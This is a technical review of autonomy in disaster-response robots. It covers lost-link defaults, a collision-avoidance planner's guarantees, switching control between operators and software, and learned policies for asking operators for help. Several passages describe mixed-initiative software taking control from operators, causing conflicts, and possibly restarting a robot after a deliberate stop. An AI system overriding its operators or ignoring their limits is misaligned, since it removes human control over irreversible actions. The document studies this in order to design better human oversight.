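A drone can't stop for long, because hovering drains the battery. In May 2026, almost 90 of about a thousand drones in a light show fell into Sydney's Darling Harbour, and reports blamed radio interference. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, point out that an aircraft cannot pull over to the side of the road. It needs a procedure for finding a landing place it can reach without endangering people below. For the drone in the stairwell, this might mean keeping enough charge to reach a clear landing on the floor below.

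The best default can change from room to room, so the operator or a rule has to change it before contact fails. Designers can also combine defaults. The third robot might continue for ten minutes within its assigned area, then return to the last place where it had a signal and park clear of the doorway.

A robot can only infer that it has lost contact from the time since its last message, so someone has to choose a time limit. If the limit is too short, the robot stops at every brief dropout, but with a three-second limit, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 6 metres before its default action begins. The timer also has to run on the robot. Khalil and Kwon's controller brakes when its video goes stale, but it runs at the operator's end, so its brake command still needs a working link.

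### Avoiding collisions without the operator

If a person steps out from behind a door one second ahead of the drone, an operator's veto would arrive too late, so the drone has to avoid the person by itself. *SANDO* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2026) presents a flight planner from MIT that is mathematically guaranteed to do this under certain assumptions.

The planner divides the next stretch of flight into short time steps and, for each step, enlarges every moving obstacle by the farthest distance it could have travelled by then. It adds a buffer for errors in the estimated position and allows for the drone's own size. In the real test flights, the obstacles' assumed top speed was 0.6 metres a second and the buffer was 0.3 metres. Excluding the allowance for the drone's size, an obstacle therefore grows on each side by 0.6 metres for a step half a second ahead and by 1.5 metres for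 one two seconds ahead. The planner also treats unseen space as occupied and can enlarge it in the same way, in case something emerges from it.

The planner then finds regions of free space for each step and fits a smooth curve through them. The curve's mathematical form ensures that all of it stays inside these regions, even between the points the computer checks. On the drone, the planner typically produced a new path every 18 to 36 milliseconds.

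Enlarging obstacles step by step leaves the drone more room to fly than enlarging them from the start to cover the worst case for the whole stretch. In the densest simulations, the drone reached its goal in all ten runs with the step-by-step method and in three of ten with the worst-case method.

The proof in the paper requires more than knowing the obstacles' top speed, although MIT's announcement quotes Kondo as saying that this is all the planner needs to know (Zewe, 2026, *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free*). The error in each obstacle's estimated position must also stay within a known bound, the software must not underestimate an obstacle's size, and the drone must follow its planned path exactly. Any moving obstacle that the software isn't yet tracking must be in space the sensors haven't seen.

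Even then, the guarantee covers only the current planned path. If the planner can't find a new path, the drone flies to the end of the current one and hovers there, where something may later hit it, so stopping is an imperfect default here too.

The drone made twelve flights among moving obstacles without a collision, but Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee "does not strictly hold on hardware". The drone's estimates of a walking person's position were off by an average of 0.43 metres, more than the 0.3-metre buffer, and it also strayed from its planned paths. On one flight, the software first tracked an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the closest approach, and 78% of its attempts to find a new path over the next 2.5 seconds failed. By comparison, the operator in the corridor example would have needed 4.5 seconds just to get a stop command to the robot.

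Late detection was also the main cause of collisions in simulation. The planner succeeded in every run at all three levels of difficulty when it received the obstacles' true positions, but its best success rates fell to 80%, 60% and 40% when it relied on a simulated onboard camera.

A loose ceiling panel in the office building could violate two of the assumptions. The software would already have mapped the panel as a fixed object, so when it fell, it would be neither a tracked moving obstacle nor hidden in unseen space. After falling about 11 centimetres, it would also exceed 1.5 metres a second, the highest vertical speed allowed for in the simulations. Raising this limit would make the planner enlarge every obstacle further, until it found no free path through a cluttered room. The operator could better handle this hazard by putting rooms with sagging ceilings off limits before the drone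 takes off.

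## Switching control between operator and robot during a mission

In a system with variable autonomy, the operator or the robot's software has to decide when to change the level of autonomy. Under human-initiative control, only the operator may change it, usually by pressing a button on the joypad. Under mixed-initiative control, the robot's software may change it too.

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* uses Jiang and Arkin's definition of mixed initiative, in which people and robots take the initiative from each other, or give it up, as opportunities arise during a mission. The initiative can be anything from steering to setting the mission's goals, and it is mixed only if every member of the team has the authority to take it over. A robot that can only ask for help, like those in the next section, doesn't meet this definition.

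The definition applies to one initiative at a time. In the damaged office building, for example, the software might be able to take over steering the first ground robot, while only the operator can decide to search the canteen first.

Under human-initiative control, the operator is in the loop for every change of autonomy level, because none happens without them. When mixed-initiative software changes the level, the operator is at most on the loop, because the change takes effect without their approval and they can only reverse it.

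### Operators who switch for themselves

In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) tested human-initiative control with 24 people, 23 of whom produced usable data. Each drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back under three conditions. In one, they used only a joystick. In another, they clicked destinations on a map and the robot drove there by itself. In the third, they could switch between the two with a button. Twice in every run, the researchers added noise to the laser scanner to disrupt automatic driving. Twice more, they gave the participant ten cards showing pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. Participants had to prioritise the cards over driving.

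With the button, an average run took 414 seconds, compared with 430 for the joystick and 484 for automatic driving. Participants had 0.57 collisions per run with the button, about as many as with automatic driving (0.61) and far fewer than with the joystick (2.43). Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were working on the cards. Workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was 41 with the button, 35 with automatic driving and 48 with the joystick. It may have been higher with the button than with automatic driving because participants had to decide when to switch. They called the arrangement "more stressful and demanding", but also "more fun".

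These results support the argument that people and robots should cover for each other, but the experiment's design strongly favoured that argument. The noise and the cards never coincided, so either the person or the software was always fit to drive. In a real building, dust may blind the scanner just as the rescue team calls on the radio. Participants had also practised with both disturbances, and the cards were hard to miss, whereas an operator studying the second robot's thermal image may easily fail to notice that the first robot has stopped.

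### How a switcher detects a problem

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin designed a mixed-initiative switcher for cases in which the operator doesn't notice. It runs a navigation planner in the background, whoever is driving. The planner knows the map, the robot's position and its destination, but ignores sensor noise and any obstacle missing from the map. From this idealised picture it continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving forward. The error is the amount by which the robot falls short:

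*e(t) = planner's speed − robot's actual speed*

A robot often slows for a moment without being in trouble, so the switcher smooths the error over time:

*E(t) = a × e(t) + (1 − a) × E(t − 1)*

With a = 0.06, each new reading makes up 6% of the smoothed error and the previous value the other 94%. In the first version, the switcher changed the level of autonomy whenever E rose above 0.07 metres a second. If the operator was driving, the software took over, and if the software was driving, the operator got the joystick back.

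Suppose the operator is steering the first ground robot down a corridor, lets go of the joystick to answer the radio, and leaves the robot standing still. The error is then 0.1 metres a second at every update. This is the largest value the switcher uses, although the robot's top speed was 0.4, because the robot's limited acceleration keeps the planner from asking for a bigger jump in speed. Starting from E = 0, the first update gives 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006. The second gives 0.006 + 0.94 × 0.006 = 0.0116. In general,

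*E(t) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.94^t)*

E reaches 0.046 after ten updates, 0.0691 after 19 and 0.0710 after 20, so the switcher takes over at the 20th update. The paper doesn't give the update rate, but at ten updates a second, 20 updates would take two seconds. If the robot stalls for only five updates, E peaks at 0.027 and then falls without triggering a switch. A robot that is constantly too slow by 0.07 or less never triggers one.

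The researchers chose the two settings, a and the threshold, to match when operators switched in the 2016 experiment. They replayed the recorded runs through the switcher with many combinations of the two and compared its switching times with the operators'. For each combination, they added up the timing differences, plus a penalty for every switch more than five seconds away from a real one, and kept the combination with the lowest total. The threshold therefore reflects when people tended to switch, which may not be the best time. An earlier analysis of those runs had found that people switched partly because they preferred one mode or expected trouble, and not only because the robot was doing badly.

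### From one threshold to three rules

The simple threshold failed in a small pilot experiment. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* reports that the switcher was oversensitive to drops in performance and changed the level of autonomy so often that it was intrusive and impractical. One weakness is that it ignored what the robot was doing. A robot backing out of a corner is moving away from its destination, so its error is as large as that of an abandoned robot. Taking control from the operator during that manoeuvre could cause a collision.

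The second version used fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. An error of 0.07, for example, is "medium" to a degree of 0.67 and "large" to a degree of 0.25. Three rules then decide what to do:

1. If the error is small or medium, keep the current level.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, keep the current level.

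The switcher follows whichever rule applies most strongly. Under the published definitions of the categories, "large" starts to apply more strongly than "medium" at an error of about 0.074, so the stalled robot in the corridor would now trigger a switch at the 22nd update instead of the 20th. The fuzzy categories therefore make little difference for a stall. The exception for reversing matters more, because it lets a driver back out of a corner for as long as necessary. The switcher also resets the smoothed error after every change of level and then waits a couple of seconds before it can switch again.

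### Mixed initiative in simulation and on a real robot

For the first test, 16 of the participants from 2016 returned to the same maze seven months later. They drove once with mixed-initiative control and once with a version in which only the software could switch control. The researchers compared these runs with the same people's earlier human-initiative runs.

The second test used a real robot in about 100 square metres of a university building. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, searched three areas for hazard signs and stuffed animals. A meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After each area, participants sketched what they had found on a floor plan, as rescue robot operators often have to do. A box that was not on the map narrowed the entrance to one office, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser scanner, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

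| Test | Control | Time (seconds) | Collisions | Workload | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 16 people | Human-initiative (earlier runs) | 418.5 | 0.63 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| | Software only | 392.3 | 0.81 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| | Mixed-initiative | 374.2 | 0.38 | 33.2 | 13.6, of which 1.3 by software |
| Real robot, 12 people | Joystick only | 366.3 | 0.25 | 38.9 | None |
| | Human-initiative | 327.9 | 0.08 | 25.9 | 9.1 |
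| | Mixed-initiative | 349.5 | 0.08 | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by software |

In simulation, mixed-initiative control was 44 seconds faster than human-initiative control and had a lower workload, but collisions did not differ significantly. The gain was surprisingly large given that the software made only about one switch per run. Reassurance may explain it. Participants solved the shape cards as fast as when they weren't driving at all, and one said that if they neglected the robot, "at least it will do something meaningful".

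The other possible reason is practice, because everyone had done the human-initiative runs first, in an identical maze. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, presented in 2019 and posted online in 2023, tested this. Twenty people drove a simulated robot on five identical runs, ten with human-initiative control and ten with mixed-initiative control. The first group's average time fell from 291 to 280 seconds and the second group's from 292 to 282, with no significant difference between the groups on either the first or the last run. The study concluded that practice partly explained the earlier advantage of mixed initiative. With groups this small, it could have missed a small benefit of mixed initiative, but it seems unlikely to have missed one of 44 seconds.

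On the real robot, mixed-initiative control did no better than human-initiative control. Participants used the joystick alone, human-initiative control and mixed-initiative control in varying order, so practice was less likely to bias the comparison. They were 38 seconds faster with human-initiative control than with the joystick alone, a significant difference. Their average time with mixed-initiative control fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either.

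### Conflict for control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin attribute the disappointing result on the real robot mainly to conflict for control, in which the operator and the software repeatedly take control back from each other. The planner had only the destination the operator last entered, such as the middle of an office. When an operator drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the robot stopped making progress towards that destination. The error grew, so the software switched to automatic driving. The operator hadn't finished reading, so they switched back. The same happened to people struggling to get past the box in the doorway.

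Participants said that some of the software's switches were sensible, but that the software was intrusive and kept them from driving freely. They took longer on runs when the software switched more often (a correlation of 0.68). Conflicts with the software may have slowed them down, or the software may have switched more often for people who were already slow.

The pause of a couple of seconds after each switch did not prevent these conflicts because they lasted longer than the pause. A longer pause would give the operator time to read the sign, but it would also leave a neglected robot standing for longer. Speed alone is not enough for the switcher to distinguish an operator who is reading the sign from one who is neglecting the robot, so it also needs information about the operator.

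*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) added two sources of information about the operator. A webcam tracks the angle of the operator's head to detect whether they are facing the screen. A program uses the robot's heading and its distance from each possible goal to estimate where the operator is trying to go, and therefore whether they are exploring something of interest.

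The new switcher has seven rules in order of priority, and the first one that applies decides. The first three cover an operator who is looking away:

- If the robot is driving itself, it carries on.
- If the robot is moving under joystick control, the software takes over.
- If the operator has control and isn't exploring, the software takes over even if the robot is standing still.

The fourth rule leaves the operator in control of the joystick when the operator is exploring. The last three are the older fuzzy rules, which apply only if no other rule does.

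Thirteen people used both the old and the new switcher to explore a simulated disaster site. With the new switcher, average collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23 per run, and the number of people with no collisions rose from five to ten. The paper prints the p-value for collisions as 0.23, which would not be significant, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.023. Conflicts fell from 9.9 to 4.8 by the experimenters' count and from 9.0 to 3.9 by the participants' count. The software switched control 5.5 times per run, down from 11.6. Completion time and workload did not change significantly.

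This is good evidence that knowing where the operator is looking and heading reduces conflict. But the experiment had no human-initiative condition, so it doesn't show that the new switcher is better than giving the operator a button. About five conflicts per run also remained.

Head angle is also a crude measure of attention. An operator can stare at the screen while listening to the radio, or look down at a floor plan while thinking about the robot. If the operator turns away to speak to a colleague while steering the third robot towards the room with the sagging ceiling, the second rule switches control to the automatic driver, which heads for the last destination on the map. The robot will enter the room if that destination is inside it. Stopping would be safer, but none of the seven rules can stop the robot.

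### Trust, sense of control and training

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) analysed questionnaires from the same 20 people who took part in the training study, so their results are not independent evidence. Over five runs with mixed-initiative control, average trust in the robot rose from 4.6 to 4.9 on a five-point scale. Participants' trust in themselves rose from 3.75 to 4.5, and their sense that they and the robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8. All three increases were significant.

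The human-initiative group's scores rose by 0.2, 0.55 and 0.45 points, not much less than the mixed-initiative group's, but none of these increases was significant. The paper suggests that the more active mixed-initiative software gave people more to become familiar with. But with ten people in each group, the data can't show that mixed initiative builds trust faster.

The study also measured locus of control, the degree to which people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. People who believed this more strongly trusted the robot less under human-initiative control, but there was no such correlation under mixed-initiative control. Perhaps people who like to be in charge find it harder to hand over control themselves than to let the software take it. The sample included nobody who mainly attributes outcomes to luck or other people, and professional robot operators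 may also have an unusual locus of control.

In the mixed-initiative group, people who felt that they and the robot understood each other better switched control fewer times and finished sooner. Switching also fell with practice, from 6.0 to 3.7 times per run, although the drop was significant only in a one-tailed test (a test for change in one direction only). Operators may have been learning when they could leave the decision to the software.

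Learning how the switcher behaves takes longer than most field teams have. Participants in the training study first spent 20 to 25 minutes on instruction and had to pass an obstacle course. After about 75 minutes of the experiment, they were still slower than an experienced member of the research team, who took 272 seconds with mixed-initiative control and 273 with human-initiative control. Plant workers at Fukushima also had only brief training for a much harder task. For a crew like that, a button that always does the same thing may be more useful than a switcher whose behaviour they have to learn.

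### Designs from 2024 to 2026

Some newer systems leave the operator in charge of switching control and try to help them do it. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) tested three scores on the operator's screen, for signs of human activity (such as personal belongings), radiation and laser scanner noise. A sound alerted the operator when a score rose. Participants drove a robot around a simulated outdoor disaster scene for five minutes, with and without the scores, while solving shape puzzles.

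When they had the scores, the 14 people in the analysis switched sooner after the situation changed. They also reported a lower workload and more confidence in their understanding of the scene, but they did not find significantly more victims. Ruan and colleagues made twelve comparisons without correcting for multiple testing, and none of the three positive results would remain significant under a strict correction. The study is best treated as a promising first test. The analysis excluded one participant who never used automatic driving and said she had "zero trust in any robot system", though a real rescue team may include someone like her.

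In *Situational Graphs for Robotic First Responders* (2024), a study of robots for dismantling drug laboratories, operators liked being able to take control, but felt more comfortable starting with teleoperation and adding autonomy than the other way round. Even when they teleoperated the robot, they benefited from background software that marked rooms they had missed.

Other systems offer more than two levels of control. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a robot team whose operator can drive a robot directly, send it to a chosen position or start a ready-made behaviour, or set objectives for the whole mission. If a robot needs the operator to choose a measuring position, it pauses its own mission until they do.

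Another approach is to shift control gradually. According to *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026), early shared-control systems switched between manual and automatic modes, while more recent ones adjust the robot's share continuously. In the office building, the software might correct the operator's steering slightly in an open corridor and strongly near a wall. This avoids sudden takeovers, but the software still has to infer what the operator wants. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin cite Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that forceful help in the wrong direction worsens performance and annoys users. An operator in a blended system can't switch the help off unless the designer adds a way to do so.

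### Mode confusion

The operator can also lose track of who is driving at every switch. In the real-robot test, mixed-initiative control switched between operator and robot about every 23 seconds on average, compared with about every ten seconds with the older switcher in the 2022 experiment.

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, defines a mode error as an action that would be correct in one mode but is taken while the device is in another. A mode error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a system that responds to the same input differently in different modes. Sarter and Woods studied the problem among airline pilots in "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" (1993).

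In the office building, the operator might think the first robot is driving itself and turn to the drone. If the robot is under joystick control, it stands still, which only wastes time. It is worse if the operator parks the third robot outside the unstable room and looks away, expecting it to stay there, but the software takes over and the robot drives on. Under human-initiative control, the operator can forget which mode they chose. Mixed initiative adds the risk that the mode changes while they are looking at something else.

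The Chiou switcher signalled each change with an aircraft-style alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message. An alarm is easy to recognise with one robot, but with four the operator also needs to know which robot it refers to. Sounds can slow people down. Some of Ruan's participants waited for the three-second warning to finish before they switched, and the researchers suggested making the joystick vibrate instead. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar cue in a system for controlling two robot arms, where the operator feels through the handles that the software has intervened.

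An operator who missed the announcement needs a display that still shows the mode. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends always showing the current mode, along with its goals and the conditions that will trigger the next change. For the parked robot, the display might read "Manual. Automatic driving starts if you look away." With that warning, the operator could lock the robot in place before turning to the drone.

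### Who has the final say

Chiou and colleagues describe a mixed-initiative robot as essentially a peer with equal authority. This means the operator and the robot can each undo what the other has just done, which can lead to conflict over control.

Panagopoulos and colleagues mention two ways to settle disputes over control. Owan and colleagues' scheme requires the side that did not propose a handover to consent to it. In the scheme by Rothfuß, Chiou and colleagues, the operator and the software negotiate, and each concedes more as time passes. Requiring consent prevents sudden takeovers, but a distracted operator may never answer, leaving the software unable to take over and help. A strict version would also let the software block the operator from taking control.

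*Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, makes it clearer who has authority. The robot carries out the mission on its own, but the operator can pause or stop it at any time and take over if it behaves unexpectedly.

| Design | Who can change the level | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Human-initiative control | The operator | The operator |
| Software-only switching, as in the simulation test | The software | The software |
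| The Chiou mixed-initiative switcher | Both | Neither, since each can reverse the other |
| The hierarchical switcher | Both | The operator while watching and exploring, the software while the operator looks away, and otherwise neither |
| Handover by consent | Either, if the other agrees | Neither, since each has a veto |
| Negotiated handover | Both, by negotiation | Whichever side does not give way |
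| Supervised missions in *Hector UI* | The operator | The operator |

The operator needs the final say over actions that can't be undone, though not over every small steering correction, and their decision should still apply after control changes hands. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that more autonomy for an agent is no substitute for respecting the limits its user has chosen. If the operator has put the unstable room off limits, the automatic driver should keep out of it no matter how it got control.

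Stopping needs similar protection, and *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that a human authorise any restart after an emergency stop. Without such a rule, the Chiou switcher could treat a deliberate stop as a stall. The robot would be stationary, not reversing, and have a large error, so after 22 updates the software would take over and start driving again.

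## Robots that decide when to ask for help

A robot that can't change its own level of autonomy can still ask the operator for help. Unlike in the mixed-initiative systems of the previous section, control then shifts only if the operator responds. For example, the second ground robot might get stuck between two filing cabinets while the operator is studying a thermal image from the third. If it doesn't send a request, it may stay there until the operator checks its screen. But if it sends one every time it slows down, the operator will spend the mission answering requests or start to ignore them.

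Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, measured how people respond to a robot's requests for help. They gave 140 people timed maintenance tasks in a virtual office, where a delivery robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. The participants led it to the right room in 29% of cases and ignored it in 45%. They helped less when they were busier. Frequent requests made little difference to people with free time, but made busy people even less likely to help. Rescue operators are there to help their robots, so they would probably ignore fewer requests, but they also tend to be busiest when something has gone wrong.

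Requests for help from driverless taxis overloaded remote workers in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm. The power cut prompted many cars to ask at once, which created a backlog and delayed the answers. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, more than 1,500 cars stalled, and Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Dust could similarly cause several robots in one building to ask for help at the same time.

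### Fixed rules

The simplest way for a robot to decide when to ask for help is to ask whenever a visible sign of trouble passes a set limit. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used two such rules as a baseline for their own method. The robot asks for help if it has moved less than 4 centimetres for more than 12 seconds, or if it has explored no new area for 10 seconds.

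An operator can learn these rules in a minute and will know why each request arrived. However, the rules ignore the robot's circumstances. A robot driving at 1 metre a second along 15 metres of corridor it has already searched will ask for help after 10 seconds, even though it is on its way to a new room.

False alarms can do more harm than the failures they are meant to catch. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) calculated the acceptable rate of false alarms for simulated robot arms, assuming that every alarm stops the attempt and starts a new one. Even with a detector that caught every failure, false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts would cause enough unnecessary restarts to outweigh the benefit of stopping early. A rule based on lack of progress, set to give about 5% false alarms, did worse than never intervening. These limits don't apply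 directly to rescue robots, because a message to an operator is usually less disruptive than a restart, and more false alarms are acceptable when a robot fails more often.

### Asking when events depart from predictions

A robot can also estimate its own competence, meaning how likely it is to complete the task. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, base this estimate on a world model, which in their tests was a simulator containing a copy of the robot and every obstacle it knew about. Their method has five steps:

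1. Before the robot sets off, the software simulates the drive ten times and stores the predicted positions for each moment.
2. It calculates a confidence that the robot will reach its goal within a time limit, such as 60 seconds, and reports this to the operator.
3. Once a second during the drive, it compares the robot's actual position with the stored prediction.
4. If the position is sufficiently surprising, it repeats the simulations from the current position, including any newly detected obstacles, and reports a new confidence.
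5. If not, the robot carries on with the old estimate.

The confidence depends on how early or late the simulated drives finish. Let *U* be the average number of seconds by which they beat the limit, counting late drives as zero, and *L* the average number by which they miss it, counting early drives as zero. The paper puts the ratio *U/L* through an S-shaped function. As printed, the formula could never give a confidence below 0.5, but taking the logarithm of the ratio first would fix this and give

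*confidence = U / (U + L)*

If eight drives take 50 seconds and two take 80, *U* is 8 and *L* is 4. The confidence is then 0.67, which the operator's screen shows as "good". If a fallen cabinet blocks the route in every simulation, *U* is zero and the confidence is "very bad".

The measure of surprise works like a p-value. It is the predicted probability of a position at least as unlikely as the actual one. Suppose the simulations predict that the robot will be 8 metres down the corridor after 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If it has reached 7 metres, the value is 0.32 and nothing happens. At 6 metres the value is about 0.046, just below the threshold of 0.05 that Conlon and colleagues used in a demonstration, so the software reassesses its confidence.

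In the simulation experiments, each check for surprise took 0.003 seconds. The software can't reassess constantly, because a full reassessment took 46 seconds on average. This is longer than the 30-second warning from a level 6 robot at the unstable room, so the countdown would have to wait for the result.

In the demonstration, a cardboard box blocked a wheeled robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor drove it around the box and handed control back. The robot then reassessed itself again, reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor always decided who drove, so this was still human-initiative control, but the robot's reports gave the supervisor better information for that decision. A robot that is doing better than predicted can also report that the operator doesn't need to intervene.

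The ten demonstration runs show that the mechanism works, but the paper's first author was the supervisor, so they don't show that it helps ordinary operators. The conditions were also easy, with printed markers on the box for the robot's camera and a motion-capture system tracking the robot's position. In the office building, the robot might not recognise the cabinet or might misjudge its own position, which would make the predictions and checks less reliable.

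### When human help is worth having

A robot's confidence indicates whether it needs help, but not whether the operator can provide it. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2025), Jiang, Sikka and colleagues had 27 people supervise a simulated robot in four tunnels. Everyone watched the same recordings and could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done next.

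The 11 novices intervened earlier than the other participants, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot stopping. The five experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover and placed waypoints that led it away from the trouble. Novices' waypoints often caused detours, and the robot did not explore significantly more or less area after their interventions than it did alone. Experienced and intermediate operators did better than the unaided robot. The analysis appears to treat each person's four trials as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

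Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediates (4.2), although only 19 participants gave ratings. Confidence was therefore a poor measure of who could help. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human intervention. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help explicitly. This preference seemed stronger among novices, but expertise had no significant effect on it.

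Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, give a formula for weighing the robot's judgement against a person's. After a failure, the robot can act on its own diagnosis, which is correct with probability *p*, or ask a person first. They measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 including the correction, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, useless 15% of the time, in which case the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, and wrong 5% of the time. The expected costs are

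*acting = 11 − 10p*

*asking = 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p*

Asking is better if *p* is below about 0.59. If the penalty for asking is 6 because the operator is busy, the threshold falls to 0.24, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask. A robot should therefore try more of its own remedies while the operator is on the radio to the rescue team, provided a wrong remedy only wastes time.

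The formula requires an accurate *p*, which the robot's software may not supply. Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models (AI models that process images and text) on simulated failures of a robot arm. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether their diagnoses were right, and they did not ask less often as the penalty for asking rose. In several cases, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list almost eliminated refusals to diagnose. These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better, but Pathak and Krishna's advice to use measured accuracy instead of stated confidence seems sensible for any model.

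Asking for help can also make things worse. A preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a driverless Waymo car that correctly stopped for a school bus in Austin in January 2026. The car asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

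### A learned policy for asking

The policy in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* considers both the robot's ability and the value of human help. At each step it chooses whether to continue alone or ask for help. It bases the choice on a window of recent data, including the robot's speed, its change in position, the area explored and the time since the last request. This window helps it distinguish a brief pause from a gradual loss of progress. The policy also uses maps that grade the nearby ground by how difficult or risky it is to cross.

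Some important facts, such as the operator's skill, are not directly visible to the robot. The researchers therefore treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of decisions made with incomplete information. A neural network condenses the recent data into a summary and produces three kinds of output from it:

- The value of each action, meaning the total reward the policy can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less.
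- A prediction, from 0 to 1, of how much progress the robot will make alone.
- A prediction, from 0 to 1, of how helpful an intervention would be.

The robot asks for help if asking has the higher value. Training the network to make the two predictions accurately ensures that its summary contains information about both the robot's prospects and the likely effect of help, though the predictions don't directly determine the decision.

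The reward depends on the area explored and on what happens after a request:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows during a step | +1 |
| It does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, the operator intervenes and the area grows | Between 6 and 11 |
| The robot asks, the operator intervenes and the area does not grow | −1 |
| The robot asks, nobody helps and it makes progress anyway | −1 |
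| The robot asks, nobody helps and it stays stuck | +1 |

For a successful intervention, the exact reward is

*1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−new area))*

One square metre of new area earns 8.3 and five earn 10.9, so gains beyond that hardly matter.

Suppose the robot is stuck, the operator will respond, and the help will work with probability *h*. If the rewards for exploring and asking are added together, the expected reward for the request is at least *6h − (1 − h)*. Ignoring later steps, asking is worthwhile if *h* is above 1/7. If a locked fire door blocks the only route, no waypoint will get the robot through, so *h* is close to zero and the expected penalty for asking outweighs the expected reward. If the robot is doing well, the operator will probably ignore the request, which also brings a penalty. The policy therefore learns to ask mainly when the robot is likely to fail and help is likely to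 work.

A weakness of the reward is that if the operator responds to an unnecessary request, the robot gets the full bonus even for progress it would have made alone. To check that help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help.

The researchers trained the policy by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded missions instead of trial and error on a robot. They divided recordings of 134 simulated tunnel missions into more than 99,000 sequences of 100 steps. They calculated the correct value for helpfulness from the area explored after an intervention, and the correct value for autonomous progress from periods when the robot was not following a human's waypoint. Recordings don't show the results of actions that were never taken, so the training also lowers the estimated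 value of actions that are rare in the data. A model based on the 27 participants in the tunnel study supplied additional interventions.

### Results in simulation and with a real robot

Jiang and colleagues first compared ways of asking for help in simulations with modelled operators, half based on novices and half on experts. Each cell of the table lists the expert result first.

| When the robot asks | Area explored (m²) | Recovery time (seconds) | Area per request (m²) |
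|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 199.0 / 189.7 | 70.5 / 100.6 | 8.3 / 4.7 |
| Predicted progress below 0.2 and predicted helpfulness above 0.2 | 218.6 / 205.4 | 43.8 / 63.5 | 14.6 / 10.8 |
| LinUCB, which learns from immediate rewards only | 224.3 / 205.8 | 38.7 / 56.7 | 16.8 / 13.2 |
| Learned policy | 232.0 / 217.0 | 29.1 / 41.2 | 21.1 / 16.7 |

The learned policy did best on every measure, but applying cut-offs to the two predictions achieved more than half of its improvement over the fixed rules in area and recovery time. A designer who wants requests that are easier to explain might accept this smaller gain. The modelled operators always responded immediately, so the results don't show how well any of the methods works when the operator is busy.

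The physical study tested this with 20 people, mostly novices, who supervised Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, outdoors. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rules and one with the learned policy. Participants placed waypoints when they thought the robot needed help, and continuously checked pictures of objects it had detected.

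| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by an intervention and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (seconds) | Not applicable | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

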